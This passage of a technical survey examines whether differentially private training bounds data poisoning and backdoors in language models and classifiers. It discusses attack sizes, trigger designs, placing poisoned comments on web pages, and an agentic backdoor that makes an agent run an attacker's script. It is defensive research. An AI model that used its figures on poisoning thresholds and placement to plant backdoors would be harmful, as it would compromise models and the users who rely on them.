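The paper tested its certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 already trained without differential privacy on other researchers' images. Only the later training on MNIST or CIFAR-10 was private, so the guarantee covers poison in those two datasets but not in the original training images. The same restriction would apply to a language model pretrained without differential privacy and then fine-tuned with it.

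### Certificates for changes to both training data and input

Profiles also make it possible to certify attacks that change the input as well as the training data. In the 2026 paper, the software adds Gaussian noise to the test image before the model classifies it. If the attacker may change the image by a distance d and the noise has standard deviation s, the change shifts the noisy image by d/s standard deviations. The training noise and the image noise are independent, so under the Gaussian estimate the two shifts combine to

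√((kμ)² + (d/s)²).

If both shifts are 1, the total is 1.41 rather than 2. A label that starts at 95%, with the runner-up at 5%, stays at 59% or higher. Adding a trigger to the image therefore weakens the guarantee less than a second, equally strong attack on the training data would.

The paper also covers attackers who can make only small changes to training images. Its method adds noise to those images too, which hides part of each change. If the change is as large as one standard deviation of this noise, the paper's bound multiplies the profile's δ values by 0.38.

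Rose and Oprea apply similar calculations without DP-SGD. They train each classifier on a random selection of noisy images, and the number of poisoned images in the selection again follows a binomial distribution. Because each image has its own noise, s poisoned images cause a shift proportional to √s. DP-SGD sums the poisoned gradients, so the shift can be proportional to s.

Rose and Oprea certified more than 45% of test images in a task with only the digits 1 and 7, against an attacker who could slightly change the test image and 2% of the training images. Weber and colleagues' method, which trains on every image, including every poisoned one, certified none at that rate. Rose and Oprea's attacker can alter existing images but not add or delete any, so the result does not cover someone who posts new material online.

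Unlike these joint certificates, the cap for generated text does not require adding noise to the prompt, because the prompt is the same on both sides of the bound.

### The cost of a certificate and the cap for text

Classifier certificates take a lot of computation, mainly because the developer has to estimate label probabilities over training runs. Liu and colleagues expected this to restrict their method to systems that are particularly sensitive to attack. The developer can train the models in parallel and has to do so only once, before deployment. Covering every mix of additions and removals in an attack with k changes also takes k + 1 profiles, or 101 for 100 changes, but calculating them needs no further training.

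The number of models also limits the strength of the certificate. Even if 1,000 models all choose the same label, a developer can be 99.9% confident only that the label's probability is at least 99.3%. This may be why Liu and colleagues' largest certificate from counting votes was 147 for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

A chatbot's open-ended answers have no leading label and no runner-up, so a certificate that one label stays ahead of another has no direct counterpart. But the profile applies to any set of outcomes, including any set of texts. If p₀ is the starting probability of that set and δₖ is the profile for the whole attack, then

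cap = 1 − max over ε of exp(−ε) · (1 − p₀ − δₖ(ε)).

This is the second half of Theorem 4.1, with the unwanted texts in place of the runner-up. The maximum includes negative values of ε, which matter most for rare behaviours. Under pure privacy, the negative values give the familiar limit exp(kε) · p₀, and the positive values give the other half of the cap.

Making a rare behaviour common can take more changed training examples than overturning a label with a 95% to 5% lead. In the CIFAR-10 run, the label was safe up to about 34 changes, but the Gaussian estimate for raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to 50% was 100 changes. A language model trained with the same q, σ and number of steps would have the same profile, because the calculation does not depend on model size or the kind of data.

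Calculating the profile does not require training any models, but the developer still needs an estimate of p₀. Even if 1,000 clean models all reliably refused a triggered request, the developer could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p₀ is at most about 0.69%. Using that bound lowers the minimum attack here from 100 poisoned examples to 52.

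## How many examples an attacker needs, and what counts as one

A guarantee against ten poisoned examples has little value if every working attack uses hundreds. Whether the bound can rule out a real backdoor depends on how many examples attackers need and how many changes each poisoned document counts as under the privacy guarantee.

### Attack sizes in pretraining

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could place. Souly and colleagues tested whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned documents matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, and also trained versions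 of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran each combination with three random seeds.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

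For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A guarantee that covered only 100 documents would rule out attacks that failed even without private training, at least for this behaviour.

An attacker can teach a model to produce gibberish with little poisoned data, but other behaviours can take far more. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then trained them on only clean data to act as agents that operate a computer's command line. The most effective poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command as if it were a technical fact.

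At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string produced a weak backdoor that worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Models trained without poison never issued the command.

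Later training accounts for part of the difference. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then trained the model to answer German questions in English. This brought the attack success rate close to zero. But that training directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would choose such training only by luck. Hu and colleagues used more general clean training, and their backdoor survived it.

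### Smaller attacks on fine-tuning

An attacker needs fewer poisoned examples when the target is fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests if three made-up Latin words followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. A formula they fitted to the results implies a 50% success rate with about 17 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and 20 in the larger one. The formula is approximate, and they warn that small changes to the data could produce a different one.

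GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch to German more than 80% of the time, for datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, moved the number needed from 20 to 90. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also reports that an attack's success often depends on a small absolute number of poisoned examples, sometimes only tens.

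All these numbers come from training without differential privacy. An attacker might need more poisoned examples against a privately trained model, because clipping and noise could make the same attacks harder.

### Placing 250 documents on the web

An attacker also has to get the poison into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would end up there. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of the pages. About 72% of the comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters.

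Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so 250 poisoned pages would take about 190,000 attempts on randomly chosen pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. If the attacker tried only pages with comment sections and could post on all of them, about 6,300 comments would be enough, a number that automated software can post.

But the comments averaged only 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. No one has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor. Graf and colleagues showed that such comments can shift which of two companies a model favours, but they set the amount of poison as a share of tokens. Their lowest share, 0.001%, is about 520,000 tokens for their largest model, or roughly 10,000 comments.

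### The ε that these attacks require

Under pure differential privacy, ruling out an attack with k examples requires an ε below ln(t/p₀)/k. For k = 250, a starting probability of one in a million and a limit of 50%, the requirement is

ε < ln(0.5 / 0.000001) / 250 = 13.12 / 250 ≈ 0.052.

The next table shows the same calculation for the other attacks, using the same starting probability and counting each document or question-answer pair as one example.

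| Attack | Poisoned examples | ε must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests, fine-tuning | 20 | 0.66 |
| Switch to German, fine-tuning | 90 | 0.15 |
| Gibberish, pretraining | 250 | 0.052 |
| Malicious command, weak backdoor | 2,500 | 0.0052 |
| Malicious command, strong backdoor | 500,000 | 0.000026 |

At ε = 0.05, 250 documents can raise the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to at most 27%. A δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ would add only 0.06 percentage points. Even for a behaviour that starts at one in a billion, ε would have to be below 0.08. A Gaussian guarantee with μ = 0.019 would also suffice.

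Each of the lower rows of the table shows how strong the guarantee must be to exclude an attacker who can place the number of examples in that row. The rows do not mean that harder attacks are more dangerous. A guarantee that covers only 250 documents is of little use against a backdoor that needs at least 2,500.

### Whether more data makes a small ε cheaper

If attackers need about 250 documents regardless of dataset size, larger datasets should help the defender, because each example then has less influence on a private model. In the Gaussian estimate for DP-SGD, μ ≈ q · √T / σ, the sampling probability q is the batch size B divided by the number of examples N.

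Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* describes a scaling law that predicts the model's loss from its size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size (here σ/B). If these stay the same while N grows tenfold, the predicted loss does not change but μ falls to a tenth, so the smallest attack that the bound allows is ten times as large. This requires no extra computation, because the training run draws its batches from a larger pool.

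Developers usually want new data to improve the model as well. If they go through the data once with batches of constant size, ten times as much data means ten times as many steps. The extra steps raise μ by a factor of about 3.2, so overall μ falls to about a third of its original value instead of a tenth. According to the announcement, using more of the privacy budget, which means accepting a larger ε, also brings diminishing returns unless the developer adds computation or data.

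Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attack requires stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. But a larger dataset also gives attackers more places to put poison, so the number of poisoned documents they can place may grow. The bound has to cover all the documents an attacker can place, not just the number an attack requires.

### VaultGemma's guarantee for several sequences

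VaultGemma is a useful test case because Google published its guarantee. According to *VaultGemma*, ε is at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The technical report gives no figure for groups of sequences. Applying the group formula with δ to the published pair produces these caps:

| Poisoned sequences (k) | Behaviour starts at 1 in a million | Behaviour starts at 1 in a billion | Clean model never shows the behaviour |
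|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00074% | 0.00000075% | 0.000000011% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.0022% | 0.000038% |
| 6 | 16% | 0.017% | 0.00028% |
| 7 | no limit | 0.12% | 0.0021% |
| 10 | no limit | 49% | 0.84% |
| 12 | no limit | no limit | 46% |
| 13 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

"No limit" means that the bound is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the probability. The last column contains only the δ term, which would be 3.4 at 13 sequences. For a behaviour that starts at a probability of one in a million, the bound passes 1 at seven sequences. That is far fewer than the 250 documents in the gibberish attack, and fewer even than the 100 that failed without private training.

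A direct group calculation for this training run could give lower caps. The technical report gives the settings it would need: 100,000 steps, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise level of about 0.61. The empty entries therefore show only that the published ε and δ cannot rule out a backdoor from a dozen poisoned sequences.

Google also tested whether VaultGemma had memorized its training data. For about a million training samples, the testers gave the model 50 tokens and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorized passages, although every earlier Gemma model they tested had reproduced some. This is consistent with a strong limit on the influence of any single sequence. However, a poisoner spreads the same lesson over many sequences, and according to the announcement, VaultGemma can generally provide information that many training sequences contain.

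### Sequences, documents and repeats

The privacy unit is whatever counts as one example in the guarantee. For VaultGemma, it is a sequence, not a web page. Google's software splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together, so the number of poisoned documents can differ considerably from k, the number of poisoned sequences.

A poisoned document of 1,680 tokens, the average in the gibberish experiment, is too long for one 1,024-token sequence. It spans two sequences if it starts near the beginning of one, but if its starting point is random, it reaches into a third about 64% of the time. So 250 such documents would change at least 500 sequences, which lowers the ε needed to rule out the attack from 0.052 to 0.026.

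Repeated documents add to the count because the guarantee counts the sequences in every copy separately. Google's training mixture draws more heavily on some sources than on others and can include a single document up to seven times, though for most sources the number is below three. Seven copies of one 1,680-token document occupy at least 14 sequences, which is enough to make the converted bound empty for any behaviour. In the worst case, VaultGemma's published guarantee therefore cannot rule out a backdoor planted with a single document. If the mixture repeated all 250 documents seven times, k would be at least 3,500 and ε would have to be below 0.004.

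Short documents are less of a problem. The documents in the agent experiment averaged about 200 tokens, so most would fit into one sequence. If they were placed at random, about one in five would cross a sequence boundary, so 2,500 documents would change roughly 3,000 sequences.

If the software packs documents by joining them end to end and then cutting them into sequences, an added document shifts all the text after it, so many sequences that contain no poison also change. The developer can keep the number of changed sequences small with an approach based on VaultGemma's zero-out convention, defining the clean dataset as the same packed sequences with the poisoned ones left blank. The starting probability then refers to a model trained on that dataset, which also lacks any harmless text that shared a sequence with the poison.

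Document-level privacy would avoid these problems. To provide it, DP-SGD would have to treat all the sequences and copies from one document as a single example and clip their combined gradient to length C. Converting the existing guarantee to cover a whole document gives too weak a bound, since 14 sequences at ε = 2 give an ε of 28 for the document.

Even with document-level privacy, an attack with 250 documents has k = 250. A larger unit, such as everything from one website, would reduce k if the attacker posted all the documents on one site, but not if the attacker spread them as comments over 250 sites.

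### Users as the unit

Google's announcement recommends user-level privacy where the developer knows which data belong to which user. The guarantee then limits the influence of everything one user contributes, so an attacker with one account has k = 1 even after writing thousands of poisoned examples.

User-level privacy is common in federated learning, where many users train a shared model without handing over their data. Each user's device trains a copy of the model on local data and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a central server. In *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, the server clips the updates and adds noise to their sum, as DP-SGD does with gradients. The attackers in its experiments may corrupt all their local data and multiply their updates by 50. The server clips the inflated updates like any others, so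 the guarantee still holds.

This approach can tolerate only a small number of malicious users. In one experiment, 200 users trained a model to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, a much easier task than writing text. At an ε of about 0.63, the model was 97% accurate on clean data, and the certificate covered up to about four malicious users, or 2% of the total, for the most secure predictions. Differences between users' data reduced this number further, because the model became less certain of its predictions.

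A user-level guarantee also covers individual examples with the same ε, since changing one example changes only one user's data. An example-level guarantee is weaker when applied to a whole user. If a user holds 100 examples, an ε of 0.1 per example becomes an ε of 10 per user. But according to the study, limiting each user's total influence can make the model less accurate, so the user-level guarantee is not always the better choice.

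User-level privacy is easier to achieve in large systems for the same reason that a small ε is easier to achieve with large datasets. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes federated learning that has grown to millions of devices, with production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. The limit for one user protects against an attacker only if the attacker cannot pose as many users. Someone who registers 250 fake accounts has k = 250 again, so the developer also needs to make fake accounts difficult or expensive to create.

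### What private training costs

VaultGemma is considerably less capable than Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size that Google trained without differential privacy. The technical report also compares VaultGemma with GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
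| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates the gap at roughly five years of progress. VaultGemma also took far more computation than a model of its size normally needs. Its 100,000 training steps processed about 53 trillion tokens, while the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give 20 billion. The large batches are needed to keep the noise small relative to the sum of the gradients.

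The loss of factual knowledge also appears in longer texts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked their claims against Wikipedia. For science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predate the articles.

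Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect than ordinary fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on new articles about AI. Wikipedia supported 32.9% of the model's claims before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, it supported 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the model had gained nothing measurable from the articles.

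These values of ε are far above the 0.052 needed to rule out an attack that uses 250 poisoned documents. Lowering ε that far would create a more basic problem, because the bound applies to truthful documents as well as malicious ones. Suppose that 250 sequences name the mayor of a small town, and that a model trained without them would give the right name once in a million attempts. At ε = 0.05, a model trained with them would give it at most 27% of the time. A developer cannot guarantee that no 250 sequences will give the model a new behaviour and also expect the model to learn reliably from any 250 sequences.

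Better training methods could reduce the other losses but not remove this one. This loss matters most for rare facts. It matters less for common knowledge, which appears in many thousands of documents, or when the model only needs to learn a general skill such as summarizing.

Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts and varied how often each appeared. At an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in every pass through the data. The bound would have allowed it to learn them all, so actual learning can fall far short of the worst case. But the dataset was small and the noise was large compared with the gradients, so the result may not apply to pretraining.

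### Data and participants outside the guarantee

A guarantee covers only the data that went through private training. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to pretraining and treats the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, as fixed, although Google had built it earlier without differential privacy. If a company fine-tunes VaultGemma without differential privacy, the guarantee doesn't limit what poison in the fine-tuning data can do, and 20 examples may be enough for a backdoor. The original bound still applies to poison in the pretraining data, as long as the company chose the fine-tuning data independently of the pretraining data.

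Many developers privately fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained without privacy. The bound does not cover the pretraining data. If a backdoor from that data makes the model comply with triggered requests 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning, the bound's starting probability is 90%. The developer also cannot rely on the noise to erase the backdoor. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning left knowledge from GPT-J's earlier training largely intact, and a backdoor might survive in the same way.

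Data preparation can also increase k before training begins. Near-duplicate removal compares documents with one another, so one added page could cause it to drop several clean ones, each of which counts as a change. A filter that judges each document separately does not increase k.

In federated learning, the guarantee also depends on who adds the noise. With user-level privacy, a trusted server clips the updates and adds the noise, so malicious users cannot avoid either step. With example-level privacy, each user's device does both. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* assumes that attackers follow this procedure, which is plausible if their devices run a program they cannot alter. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider attackers who control the whole device and send updates without the required noise. The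 example-level bound does not apply to these attackers.

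## What happens when privately trained models are attacked

An empty bound leaves open whether an attack will work. Researchers have tested this by poisoning the training data of privately trained models and counting how often the attack succeeded.

### A backdoor in a sentiment classifier

The clearest test on a large language model is in the September 2026 version of *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), which describes a software library for measuring how a defence against one risk affects other risks. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, on 67,349 sentences from film reviews. They gave it a classification head, a small final layer that labels each sentence positive or negative, so the model did not write text.

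The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random position in some training sentences and gave all of these sentences the same label. The table shows the attack success rate on test sentences containing "cf", averaged over five training runs.

| Poisoned sentences | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
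| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 poisoned sentences (0.1% of the data), the backdoor worked almost every time in the ordinary model but had hardly any effect on the private ones. With 673 sentences, it worked about half the time in the private models at either ε, and with 3,367 sentences, private training gave no protection. Six sentences were too few for a reliable attack even on ordinary models, where the success rate ranged from 2.1% to 33.9% in a second set of five runs.

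Ordinary models trained on clean data labelled 95.8% of normal test sentences correctly. With 67 poisoned sentences in the training data, the private models labelled 94.2% correctly at ε = 8 and 90.1% at ε = 1. Across all four attack sizes, private training lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 at ε = 1.

Waheed and colleagues do not report how often a clean model gives the attacker's label to sentences containing "cf", so the starting probability is uncertain. The private models also seem biased against that label. At ε = 1 they got about 10% of normal sentences wrong, but gave the attacker's label to only 2% of the triggered ones. This bias may lower the success rates by a few points, but it can hardly explain a fall from 98.9% to 2.0%.

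For comparison, the researchers tried ONION, a filter that deletes words that a language model rates as unlikely in context. The attack's success rate stayed between 6.8% and 8.3% for every number of poisoned sentences tested, up to 3,367, and accuracy fell by about two points. ONION found "cf" in every triggered sentence, but it would have more trouble with a trigger made of ordinary words, while DP-SGD does not depend on detecting the trigger.

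### Tests on models that write text

Most experiments with private training and backdoors use classifiers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, studied private training as a defence for text classifiers, partly because other defences were specific to particular attacks. Results for classifiers do not necessarily carry over to chatbots, because a classifier has only a few possible outputs, while a chatbot with a backdoor has to produce a long and useful answer to a request that may not resemble any poisoned example.

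The closest recent test on a model that writes text is in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026). The attacker hides malicious code in the software that comes with a model, so that a company fine-tuning the model on its own computers exposes secrets from its data. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time in the main tests, and DP-SGD at ε = 4 reduced this to 0%. But when the model needed fine-tuning to learn a new skill, private training also removed over half of the improvement.

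This attack is data theft rather than poisoning, and the group bound does not cover it because the attacker controls the training code. The paper points out that the malicious code could detect DP-SGD and switch it off. Still, the experiment suggests that DP-SGD can stop a generative model from memorizing a few specific strings. It does not show whether DP-SGD would stop a backdoor like "BadMagic", which teaches a general rule through many different examples.

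### Does the pattern follow the group bound?

Waheed and colleagues write that their results follow the bound of Ma and colleagues, under which an attacker needs at least ln(τ)/ε records to improve the attack by a factor of τ. The results fit the bound in general direction, since private training stopped small attacks and failed against large ones, but the numbers do not fit.

The success rates with six poisoned sentences suggest a starting probability of about 1%. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, three poisoned sentences could raise this to at most 20%, four to 55% and five to 99.3%. The bound therefore rules out almost nothing from five sentences onwards. With 67 sentences, it is within one part in 10²⁹ of 100%. At ε = 8, the bound is 99.97% even for a single sentence.

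The paper doesn't state δ, but if it was 10⁻⁵, even the tighter Gaussian estimate allows the backdoor to work half of the time with as few as nine poisoned sentences at ε = 1 and two at ε = 8. With 67 poisoned sentences, the bound allows a success rate of 100% as well as the 2.0% that the researchers measured, so it cannot explain why the attack failed.

The effect of ε doesn't fit this explanation either. Under the bound, the size of the smallest attack that could succeed is inversely proportional to ε, so attacking a model trained at ε = 8 should take about an eighth as many poisoned sentences as attacking one trained at ε = 1. At ε = 1, the attack worked half the time with 673 sentences. An eighth of that is about 84, but at ε = 8 an attack with 67 sentences succeeded only 3.6% of the time, and one with 673 did little better than at ε = 1. Most of the protection must come from something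 the two private models share.

Clipping probably explains why 67 poisoned sentences among 67,349 have little effect. In ordinary training, once the model labels normal sentences well, their gradients are short, while the poisoned sentences still have a high loss and long gradients. A few dozen of them can then strongly influence each update. With clipping, each poisoned sentence counts for no more than a normal sentence whose gradient reaches the limit. Waheed and colleagues similarly describe the 67 sentences as outliers that clipping and noise suppress, and the 3,367 as a group large enough for the model to learn from because their gradients share a direction.

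Separating the two effects requires a model trained with clipping but no noise. The researchers did not train one, but earlier studies with smaller models included one.

### Clipping without privacy

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that across different poisoning attacks, poisoned examples tend to produce gradients that are longer than those of clean examples and point in different directions. DP-SGD limits the length of gradients and adds noise that alters their direction, so they tested it as a defence whether or not its settings gave meaningful privacy.

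One of their models sorted customers into 100 groups based on purchases. The attacker tried to make it misclassify one chosen customer by adding a single poisoned record with a correct-looking label. This worked for 46.6% of the targets in ordinary training, but for only 9.3% when the researchers clipped gradients to a length of 0.1 and added no noise. Another attack succeeded in ordinary training but failed with DP-SGD. Its poisoned gradients were on average 7.5 times as long as the clean ones in ordinary training, but 1.1 times as long with clipping and a little noise.

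Without noise, ε is infinite and the bound gives no limit, so clipping must have stopped these attacks for reasons the guarantee doesn't capture.

Clipping largely failed to stop attacks that used several poisoned records, because the records' clipped gradients add up when they share a batch. These attacks succeeded for more than 94% of the targets at every clipping length, although the average number of records needed rose from about 1.1 to 5.4 at the tightest setting. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 times the clipping length, with a looser clipping length of 4, reduced success to 7.1% and raised the average number of records needed to 27.5. It also cut the model's accuracy by about three quarters.

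Clipping failed against an attack designed to reduce overall accuracy. There were 40% as many poisoned images as clean ones, and almost all were copies of three pictures of clothes, which is why Hong and colleagues call the poison unrealistic. An ordinary model lost 17.8% of its accuracy, and a model with gradients clipped to a length of 2 lost 21.7%. The result still shows that clipping offers little help when a large part of the data pushes the model in the same direction.

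### Attacks weaker than the worst case

The bound has to cover the best possible attack, and most experiments use much weaker ones. The "cf" attacker chose sentences at random and did not adapt them to private training. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, under the Gaussian estimate, 673 poisoned sentences could shift the result by up to about 180 standard deviations. The measured rise from about 1.3% to 50.2% corresponds to a shift of 2.2 standard deviations.

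Ma and colleagues tried to get closer to the worst case by designing poison specifically for private learners. Their attack starts with real training examples and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the attacker's expected loss. The attacker estimates this direction by sampling the training noise. The most effective version first changes all the examples, then selects the k that changed most as the ones to poison.

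Researchers attacked simple linear models at low values of ε. In one test, the data described the spines of 310 patients, and ε was 0.1. By changing up to 100 records, the attacker pushed the model towards classifying ten similar patients with abnormal spines as normal. The attack worked both when the learner added noise to its loss function before fitting the model and when it added noise to the finished model.

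The attacks achieved less than the theorem allowed. In a test with 317 artificial data points, the attacker tried to move the model's parameters toward a chosen target. The error was half the squared distance between the parameters and the target. It averaged 3.43 after the attacker changed ten points and 1.20 after the attacker changed all 317. At ε = 0.1, the theorem would allow 317 changes to reduce the original error by a factor of about 60 trillion.

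Part of this gap is unavoidable. The learner's noise keeps moving the parameters away from the target, and no choice of data can remove it, so the average cost cannot come close to zero. Ma and colleagues suggest that a better attack might also exist. An attack could fail because of the noise or because it was not the best one available, so its failure is weak evidence that a model is safe.

*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how much the choice of attack matters. It tested a stronger attack, which alters training images so that their gradients push the model in the direction the attacker wants. The attack succeeded in 86.25% of trials against DP-SGD with a noise level of 0.01, which is far too little noise for a useful privacy guarantee. Blending four training images into one cut the success rate to 5%, but the rate rose to 55% when the attacker adapted the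 poison to this defence.

### Is privacy itself a defence?

*Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) argues that privacy on its own does not protect against poisoning, and that DP-SGD resists some attacks because clipping makes it robust.

To test privacy without clipping, the researchers trained a linear classifier with noise added to its loss function. As ε grows, this method becomes ordinary training, so any difference between the two comes from privacy. The classifier learned to distinguish handwritten threes from fives, and the attacker replaced five training images with mislabelled copies of one test image. The researchers measured the loss on that image and scaled it so that 0 matches an ordinary model trained without poison and 1 matches an ordinary model trained with it.

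| Training method | Median score |
|---|---|
| Private, ε = 2 | 9.2 |
| Private, ε = 1 | 16.5 |
| Private, ε = 0.5 | 27.3 |
| Clipping to length 0.2, no noise | 0.24 |

By this measure, private training was many times worse than no defence, and stronger privacy made it even worse. Poisoning most affected the images that private models most often misclassified without any poison. Clipping alone did better, but it beat ordinary training in only 60% of cases at a clipping length of 0.2 and 45% at 0.1.

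These results do not contradict the theorem. The theorem limits how much poisoning can change a private model, whereas the results compare poisoned private models with poisoned ordinary ones. Suppose that poisoning raises the chance that an ordinary model misclassifies an image from 1% to 10%, and the chance that a private model does so from 20% to 21%. Poisoning has hardly changed the private model, as the bound guarantees, but the private model is still wrong about twice as often as the poisoned ordinary model.

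Oprea and Jagielski say that the theorem is more useful to someone who must train privately, perhaps because of regulations, and wants to know how robust the training will be. Someone deciding whether to adopt private training needs the comparison with ordinary training. That comparison counts errors caused by noise as damage, which is reasonable because the user gets a wrong answer either way. But the scores may exaggerate the harm, because if five mislabelled images barely affect the ordinary model, a small loss from noise looks large by comparison.

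The film-review experiment favours private training even by Oprea and Jagielski's standard. With 67 poisoned sentences, the ordinary model followed the trigger 98.9% of the time and the private models 2.0% or 3.6% of the time, while private training reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 5.7 points. Their main claim could still be right, since clipping may account for most of the difference.

In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) found that noise does contribute to the defence. They attached a small patch to half of the training images in one class and relabelled them as another class. Without a defence, the patch worked on 98.1% of test images in CIFAR-10 and all of them in MNIST. More noise in DP-SGD lowered both the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean images. The loss of accuracy depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients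 into parameter changes, and plain gradient descent offered the best trade-off.

This sensitivity to settings may explain why studies disagree. Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE, a method in which many "teacher" models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on the labels for a new "student" model, with noise added to the votes. PATE resisted the backdoor too, which they attribute mainly to the separation of the data rather than the noise. With careful tuning, methods that keep only the labels private sometimes stopped the attack with less loss of accuracy than DP-SGD, although they protect less of each person's data.

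Oprea and Jagielski acknowledge evidence against their view. They cite a federated learning experiment in which adding noise gave more protection than clipping alone, and another experiment, with much larger models, in which private training helped detect backdoors. They suggest that noise may affect neural network training in ways that do not appear in linear models.

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on the effect of any attack, but at the usual values of ε the limit is useful only against a handful of poisoned examples. In the evidence so far, clipping and noise often protect against larger attacks too, but this protection is not guaranteed, and an attacker who knows about them may find a way around them.

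### Using poison to measure ε

The group bound also works in reverse. If poisoning k examples raises the probability of a behaviour from p₀ to pₖ and δ is negligible, the training procedure must have

ε ≥ ln(pₖ/p₀) / k.

A successful attack can audit a privacy guarantee. Suppose that two poisoned examples raise the probability of a behaviour from 1% to 50%, a factor of 50. The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.91, so ε must be at least half of that, or about 1.96. If the developer had promised ε = 1, the proof or the software would contain a mistake.

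In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea used this method to find out how loose the proved values of ε are. They trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on poisoned data, then counted how often a test declared each kind of model poisoned. The counts only estimate the two probabilities, so they used cautious limits for both to get a lower limit on ε that held with 99% confidence. With one poisoned example, that lower limit could not have exceeded 4.54, even if the test had identified all 1,000 models correctly.

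An ordinary backdoor attack, which used a white square in the corner of pictures of clothes, gave very weak lower bounds on ε. When training used clipping but no noise, the highest bound was 0.11, although the guaranteed ε for this training is infinite. An auditor who relied on this attack would have greatly overestimated the model's privacy.

The researchers therefore designed poisoned examples that would still have an effect after clipping. They chose the direction in which the clean data varied least, where even a small change is noticeable. They inserted one to eight copies of an example pointing in that direction, with the label to which a model trained on clean data gave the lowest probability. The next table gives their highest lower limits for a small neural network trained on pictures of T-shirts and trousers.

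| Proved ε | Measured, same starting weights in every run | Measured, usual random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
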